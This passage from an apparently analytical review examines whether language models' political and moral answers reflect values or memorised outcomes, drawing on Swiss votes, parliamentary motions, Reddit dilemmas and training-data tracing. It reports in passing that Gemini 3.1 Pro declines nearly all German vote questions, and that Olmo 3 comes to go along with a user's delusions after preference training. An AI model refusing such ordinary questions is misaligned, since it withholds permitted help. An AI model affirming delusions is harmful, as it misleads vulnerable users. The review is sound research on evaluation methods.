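A full comparison of a value predictor with a nearest-precedent predictor requires dozens of new proposals for which the two make different predictions. Existing experiments are more limited, but several use votes or moral dilemmas so recent that at least some of the tested models could not have trained on the outcomes.

### Swiss referendums and a policy questionnaire

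Barmettler gave models two political tests. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. Its 75 questions are about policies such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The possible answers are yes, rather yes, rather no and no. Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament.

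The second test used 48 national votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine models received the title, date and official summary of each proposal and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 98% of these questions in German, so the main analysis covers the other eight models. Gemini declined only 13% when it received the full official text, with arguments from both sides.

For each model, Barmettler ordered six parties from left to right and calculated the rank correlation between a party's position and the model's agreement with it. A negative correlation means the model agrees more with the left. The correlation averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the votes, and it was higher on the votes for all eight models (p = 0.008). Five models agreed most with the Social Democrats or the Greens on the questionnaire, but with the Centre party on the votes. Claude Opus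 4.6 agreed most with the Green Liberals, who are slightly left of centre, on both tests.

Barmettler concludes that a model may favour progressive principles without supporting the laws that would put them into practice. Part of the result, however, comes from a tendency to reject proposals of any kind. Grok 4.20 answered no to 94% of the proposals and Mistral Large to 83%, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommend a yes more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will often disagree with them even if it shares their aims.

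The questionnaire can also serve as a crude value predictor. If it measured a general value, the models furthest left on it should have sided most with the left in the votes. They did not (the correlation was −0.25), but with eight models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. A single left-right score is also a much weaker predictor than separate weights for considerations such as cost and personal freedom.

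Some models' answers depended heavily on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the votes, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral answered yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it declined to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. A tester would have concluded that Mistral opposed change if they used only German, but favored it if they used only Romansh.

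### Could the models have recalled the results?

GPT-5.4's answers matched the popular result in 47 of the 48 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6's matched it in 46. The study's figures imply that voters rejected 26 of the proposals, so a model that always answered no would have matched 54% of the results. In 13 of the votes, the winning side got 55% or less. Both models matched 12 of those 13. Someone with a 55% chance of being right on each vote would do that well about once in 200 attempts.

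Barmettler calls memorization the most serious problem for this part of the study and tries to check for it by comparing votes from before and after each model's release. The paper gives figures for two models.

| Model | Matched before release | Matched after release | 95% interval for the later votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 32 of 40 (80.0%) | 6 of 8 (75.0%) | 35% to 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 of 40 (75.0%) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 24% to 91% |

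Neither fall is statistically significant, but eight votes are far too few for this to be evidence against pure memorization, as Barmettler takes it to be. Under the study's test (Fisher's exact test), Command A's fall would have been significant only if it had matched three or fewer of the eight. If Command A had recalled many of the earlier results and could only guess the later ones, it would still have had a 64% chance of matching four or more, and the fall would not have been significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the match rate from 80% to 60%, a tester would need about 80 votes on each side of the release date, and Switzerland takes roughly eight years to hold 80 votes.

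The paper also doesn't report this check for GPT-5.4 or Claude, which need it more because they matched nearly all of the results. It reports the check for Command A and Llama, which matched 79% and 73% of the results overall, so there is little reason to suspect them of memorization.

The published figures allow a better check for GPT-5.4. Switzerland held no national votes between Llama's release in April 2025 and late September, so the eight votes after Llama's release also came after GPT-5.4's training cutoff, which Zhang and Stadie put in August 2025. GPT-5.4 missed only one result in the whole set, so it matched at least seven of those eight. Unless its post-training data included later news, it was not recalling these results. It may have shared the typical voter's views, guessed which side would win, or guessed the government's recommendation, which Swiss voters usually follow. This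 is decent evidence that recall doesn't explain all of GPT-5.4's matches, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers on the other 40 votes.

Recall could indirectly explain some of the move towards the centre, although Barmettler argues that it could not, because remembering a result does not determine which party's recommendation a model matches. If centre parties are usually on the winning side, a model that only repeats the results will agree with them most. Recall could therefore have made GPT-5.4 and Claude look centrist, while Grok and Mistral looked centrist because they kept answering no.

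The paper also cites the models' inconsistency across languages as evidence against memorization, since a memorized result should be the same in every language. That is a fair point about Mistral and Llama, but GPT-5.4 and Claude matched the most results and were also the most consistent across languages, as we would expect if they had memorized the results. A useful follow-up would leave the title and date out of the prompt, and ask each model separately for the exact share of yes votes.

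### Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions

Parliaments vote much more often than the Swiss public does. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected motions from three countries and each party's votes on them. They removed the preambles, which often argue for the motion, and asked models to vote for or against the remaining text. For the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain.

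| Parliament | Period | Motions | Parties | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 | Left-wing parties, including the Party for the Animals | Party for Freedom (PVV), Forum for Democracy |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 | Left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

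These results seem to contradict the Swiss ones, since here the models stayed on the left when they voted on real proposals. But the two studies tested different models. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all much weaker than the Swiss study's flagship models. A motion may also only ask the government to look into something, which is easier to support than a binding law. If left-wing parties voted for more of the motions than right-wing parties did, a model that supported almost everything would look left-wing, just as a model that rejects almost everything looks centrist in Switzerland. Comparing the models only on motions that divided the left would help to distinguish a left-wing disposition from a tendency to support almost everything.

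Chen and colleagues also used the parties' votes to place the models on a scale political scientists use to rate parties. The models were near the middle on Dutch economic questions and well to the right of the progressive parties on cultural ones, although they had agreed most with the left on the votes themselves. The same answers can therefore support quite different descriptions of a model's politics.

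The main results do not separate motions by the models' training cutoffs, but the motions' dates allow a partial check for memorization. All the Dutch motions came after GPT-3.5 Turbo's cutoff of September 2021, so its training data cannot include the parties' votes on them. Only about the last 14 months of Dutch motions came after GPT-4o mini's cutoff of October 2023. The Norwegian and Spanish collections start well before either cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Dutch results are therefore the least open to memorization in the study, though its training data could still have included years of earlier debate showing where each party stood on nitrogen limits or asylum.

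In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues told the models which party had proposed each motion and varied the name. They measured the effect of naming party x as

EBI(x) = 100 × (1/n) × Σ [ R(x, i) − R(none, i) ]

R is 1 if the model supports motion i and 0 if it opposes it, "none" means the prompt names no party, and n is the number of motions. A score of −10 means naming the party lowers the model's support by 10 percentage points. Right-wing parties had the most consistently negative scores, and GPT-4o mini's were especially strong in all three countries. Naming any party made Llama 2 more supportive, most of all in Spain.

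Because the text of the motion stays the same, anything the model has memorized about it should affect both terms and mostly cancel out. The experiment is therefore informative for both new and old motions. A model that withdraws its support when the PVV is named is not judging the proposal on its content alone. It may be following a party line, or it may reasonably expect the PVV to mean something different by the same vague sentence.

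Collections of parliamentary votes could supply the large number of test cases that Swiss ballots cannot. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) links about 22,000 speeches in the European Parliament to 969 recorded votes. A tester could add the votes from each new session and keep the earlier ones for comparison.

### Moral dilemmas from Reddit

Every month, people describe thousands of new quarrels on the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", and readers judge who was at fault. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judge them. They chose those months to reduce overlap with the models' training data. The posts were certainly not in the training data of Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024.

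Another model then rewrote every post in 11 ways without changing the underlying conflict. Adding, removing or altering a trivial detail changed 7.5% of the verdicts. That is no more than chance would produce, since the models' verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of the posts when they judged the same text three times. Adding a sentence meant to sway the judge changed 10.8% of the verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%, with 27.3% changing in the third person and 21.3% in the first.

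How the models were asked mattered about as much. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three prompts on a sample of 1,200 texts. The prompts differed only in where the instructions appeared and whether the verdict or the explanation came first. On average, the models gave the same verdict under any two prompts 67.6% of the time. When the models received only the story, with no instruction to judge it, the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary posts, because the sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict and so over-represented disputed cases.

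The changes in point of view also removed the forum's vocabulary, which makes the 24.3% harder to interpret. A model cannot have memorized the verdict on a post from 2025, but it has probably trained on years of earlier posts and learned how the forum tends to judge. The forum's abbreviations and stock phrases may prompt the model to judge the same way. If so, some verdicts changed because those phrases were missing, not because the narrator was different. A retelling that changed the narrator but kept the forum's language would separate the two effects.

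In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such cues. They collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 and had GPT-4o mini retell each one as an ordinary dilemma. They then asked the same model three times whether each new version seemed to come from the forum, and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that it never linked to the forum.

This filter is strict, but it relied on GPT-4o mini to check its own rewriting, and another model might have recognized more of the posts. A model could also remember a verdict without recognizing the forum, or the reverse. The filter discarded nearly 93% of the material, so the surviving posts may be unusual. The paper tested models from six families but describes the posts as later than the cutoff only for the GPT models.

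The results give little sign that models had memorized individual threads. Russo and colleagues compared the share of readers who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that called it acceptable. The GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average. They did well where readers agreed, but were off by about 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas, often because they gave the same answer nearly every time. A model that remembered the comments should have reproduced the disagreement.

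The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2% of theirs. The values a model mentions may differ from those that determine its verdicts.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), who also ran the rewriting experiment, had models debate the 1,000 most disputed posts from early 2025. They chose GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash partly because the models' training cutoffs came before the posts. When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. Claude changed its verdict in 28.2% of its debates with GPT-4.1, and Gemini did in 41.2%.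 But when the models answered in turn, the model that went first strongly influenced GPT-4.1. Whether GPT-4.1 appears principled or compliant may therefore depend on whether the models answer together or in turn.

### Unstable verdicts and claims about values

A model can have values even if its verdicts change. In a close case, a small push is enough to change the verdict of a model that weighs the same considerations every time. Suppose such a model has a 55% chance of blaming the narrator, and retelling the story in the third person lowers the log-odds by 0.4. The chance falls to 45%, and the usual verdict changes. In a clear case, the same push lowers the chance only from 88% to 83%, and the usual verdict stays the same.

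The Reddit results are mostly consistent with this. Rewriting the posts changed 54.0% of the verdicts that nobody was at fault but only 8.9% of those that blamed the other person. Models that gave varied answers to the original post were also more likely to change their verdict after a rewrite.

The direction of the changes is a bigger problem. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the prompt, 1,715 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and only 395 went the other way. Random variation in close cases would not produce such a lopsided result, although the prompt without instructions probably accounts for much of it. Whether a tester found the model stern or lenient would therefore depend on the prompt they used.

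A tester who claims that a model holds a value should therefore average over several prompts and points of view, and report how much these affect the results. If changing a morally relevant fact changes the model's verdict in 30% of cases, that is far above the 7.5% for trivial details but not far above the 24.3% for a retelling. The tester should also vary the identity of the person asking, which Törnberg and Schimmel found can change political answers even more.

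### How the studies compare

The table applies the same questions to each experiment. "New cases" means those that at least one tested model could not have trained on.

| Study | New cases | Remaining route for recall | Comparison with older cases | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barmettler | 8 votes | Title and date in the prompt | Yes, by release date | Popular results and party recommendations |
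| Chen and colleagues | Up to 2,701 Dutch motions | Known party positions | No | Party votes |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva (rewritten posts) | 2,939 posts | The forum's habits | No | Verdict on the original post |
| Russo and colleagues | 1,618 posts | Retold posts that a model still recognizes | No | Readers' verdicts |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen (debates) | 1,000 posts | The forum's habits | No | The model's own first verdict |

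The Swiss study has too few new votes. The Reddit studies have plenty of new posts but, unlike the Swiss study, no older ones for comparison. Adding a few thousand posts from early 2023 would take little effort. A tester could then use an older model as a control, and the forum readers' judgments in place of a newspaper's recommendations, as long as readers disagreed about as much over the old posts as over the new ones.

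A more basic gap is that none of these baselines shows how a model would answer if it copied its position on the most similar old case. Jung and colleagues had some of the material for such a test. They took some of their everyday dilemmas from 2025 Reddit posts and others from a previously published dataset, so they could have tested whether answers to the old dilemmas predict answers to the new ones.

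These collections also go out of date like any published test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) warns against treating post-2026 models' results on its scenarios as evidence about unseen cases.

### Tracing stances to the training data

With some open models, a researcher can search the training text for the opinions a model expresses. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, did this for 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, they searched five large training collections for keywords such as "lethal injection". Llama 3 70B then rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. They asked each of eight models for its view of each case 30 times and compared the answers with the documents and with a survey of the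 American public.

Two versions of OLMo, an open model, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, the collection they were trained on. Most of the models had no significant correlation with public opinion. The OLMo models and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with the training collections than with any group of people surveyed.

This does not show that each model learned its views from its own collection, because nearly all the models correlated with Dolma, including ones that had not trained on it. Llama 3 70B was also both tested and used to rate the documents, so its own slant could have made its views and those in the documents look more alike. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with people's on 80 documents (a rank correlation of 0.68), which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

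In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open model families. In the pretraining data, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, though most documents had no political slant. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection, the balance of opinion in the data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the models' stances.

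That figure is high, but it comes from only eight issues. The pretraining collections were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training data about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish a cause. To establish one, a researcher has to change the data and retrain the model, as Tice and colleagues did with documents about AI.

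### The stage at which stances form

Bhatia and colleagues did retrain models, though only from post-training onwards. They used two fine-tuning datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position in question. The models' stances shifted in the same direction as their training data. The shift happened early in training. For example, a small Llama model trained on WildChat came close to its highest level of neutrality on immigration within the first 9% of training.

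Ordinary preference training seems to have changed little afterwards because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets usually take the same position and differ mainly in style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. With these pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, raised the probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) hardly changed it, because PPO penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point.

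Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 already leaned the same way on the eight issues before any post-training. This is compatible with the finding of Bhatia and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict over which stage matters. Pretraining may set the direction of a stance, and fine-tuning may determine whether the model states it openly or stays neutral. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had a much stronger slant than its pretraining data, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and could have reinforced the existing lean. Bhatia and colleagues did not study pretraining, so their experiment cannot show where the initial lean came from.

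Preference training can also change a model's values unintentionally. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* ranked 265 values in Olmo 3 at each stage of training, using 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. Values related to safety rose during fine-tuning and fell again during preference training. Many of the rankings partly reflected how often the model refused requests, so the change may have been mainly a single shift in its readiness to comply, rather than separate shifts in many values.

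### What tracing can show that dates cannot

Researchers cannot tell from a date alone how many opinions about an issue a model has trained on, which way those opinions leaned, or whether they came from web pages or from answers that the developer wrote. They can check these things in a model whose training data is open.

For the fireworks ban, a researcher could search an open model's training data for arguments about fireworks, noise and frightened animals, and count how many favour a ban. If 80% do and the model supports the ban, it may be recalling the majority opinion. If most oppose a ban and the model still supports it, such recall is a poor explanation, and the researcher can look for a source in post-training. The search could also identify new events with few close precedents. A vote held after the cutoff on a subject almost absent from the data would be a far better test of a value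 than a vote chosen by date alone.

The researcher could then remove the documents about fireworks and train the model again. If the model's support for the ban disappeared but its views on lawnmowers and glass buildings stayed the same, the support depended on those documents. If the model still supported the ban, its support came from something broader than those documents. Like measuring counterfactual memorization, this requires access to the training data and new training runs.

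Tracing answers to individual documents also has a limit, which *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* illustrates with Olmo 3. After preference training, the model began to go along with a user's delusions in one test. The most influential training example that the researchers found rewarded compliance, but the data also contained examples that rewarded refusal, and the tracing method did not show why these failed to prevent the change. Finding the most influential example also doesn't show whether the model copied it or learned a general habit from thousands of examples, because every answer has a most influential example in either case.

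The researchers therefore tried to predict how training on a whole dataset would change a model's values before doing the training. Their predictions were generally better than chance, though they call the results somewhat inconclusive. A random 1% of the data gave similar predictions to the full set, which suggests that the examples responsible were spread throughout. If a value comes from such a diffuse pattern, searching for a single source article won't reveal its origin, so finding no article about fireworks rules out only the simplest kind of recall.
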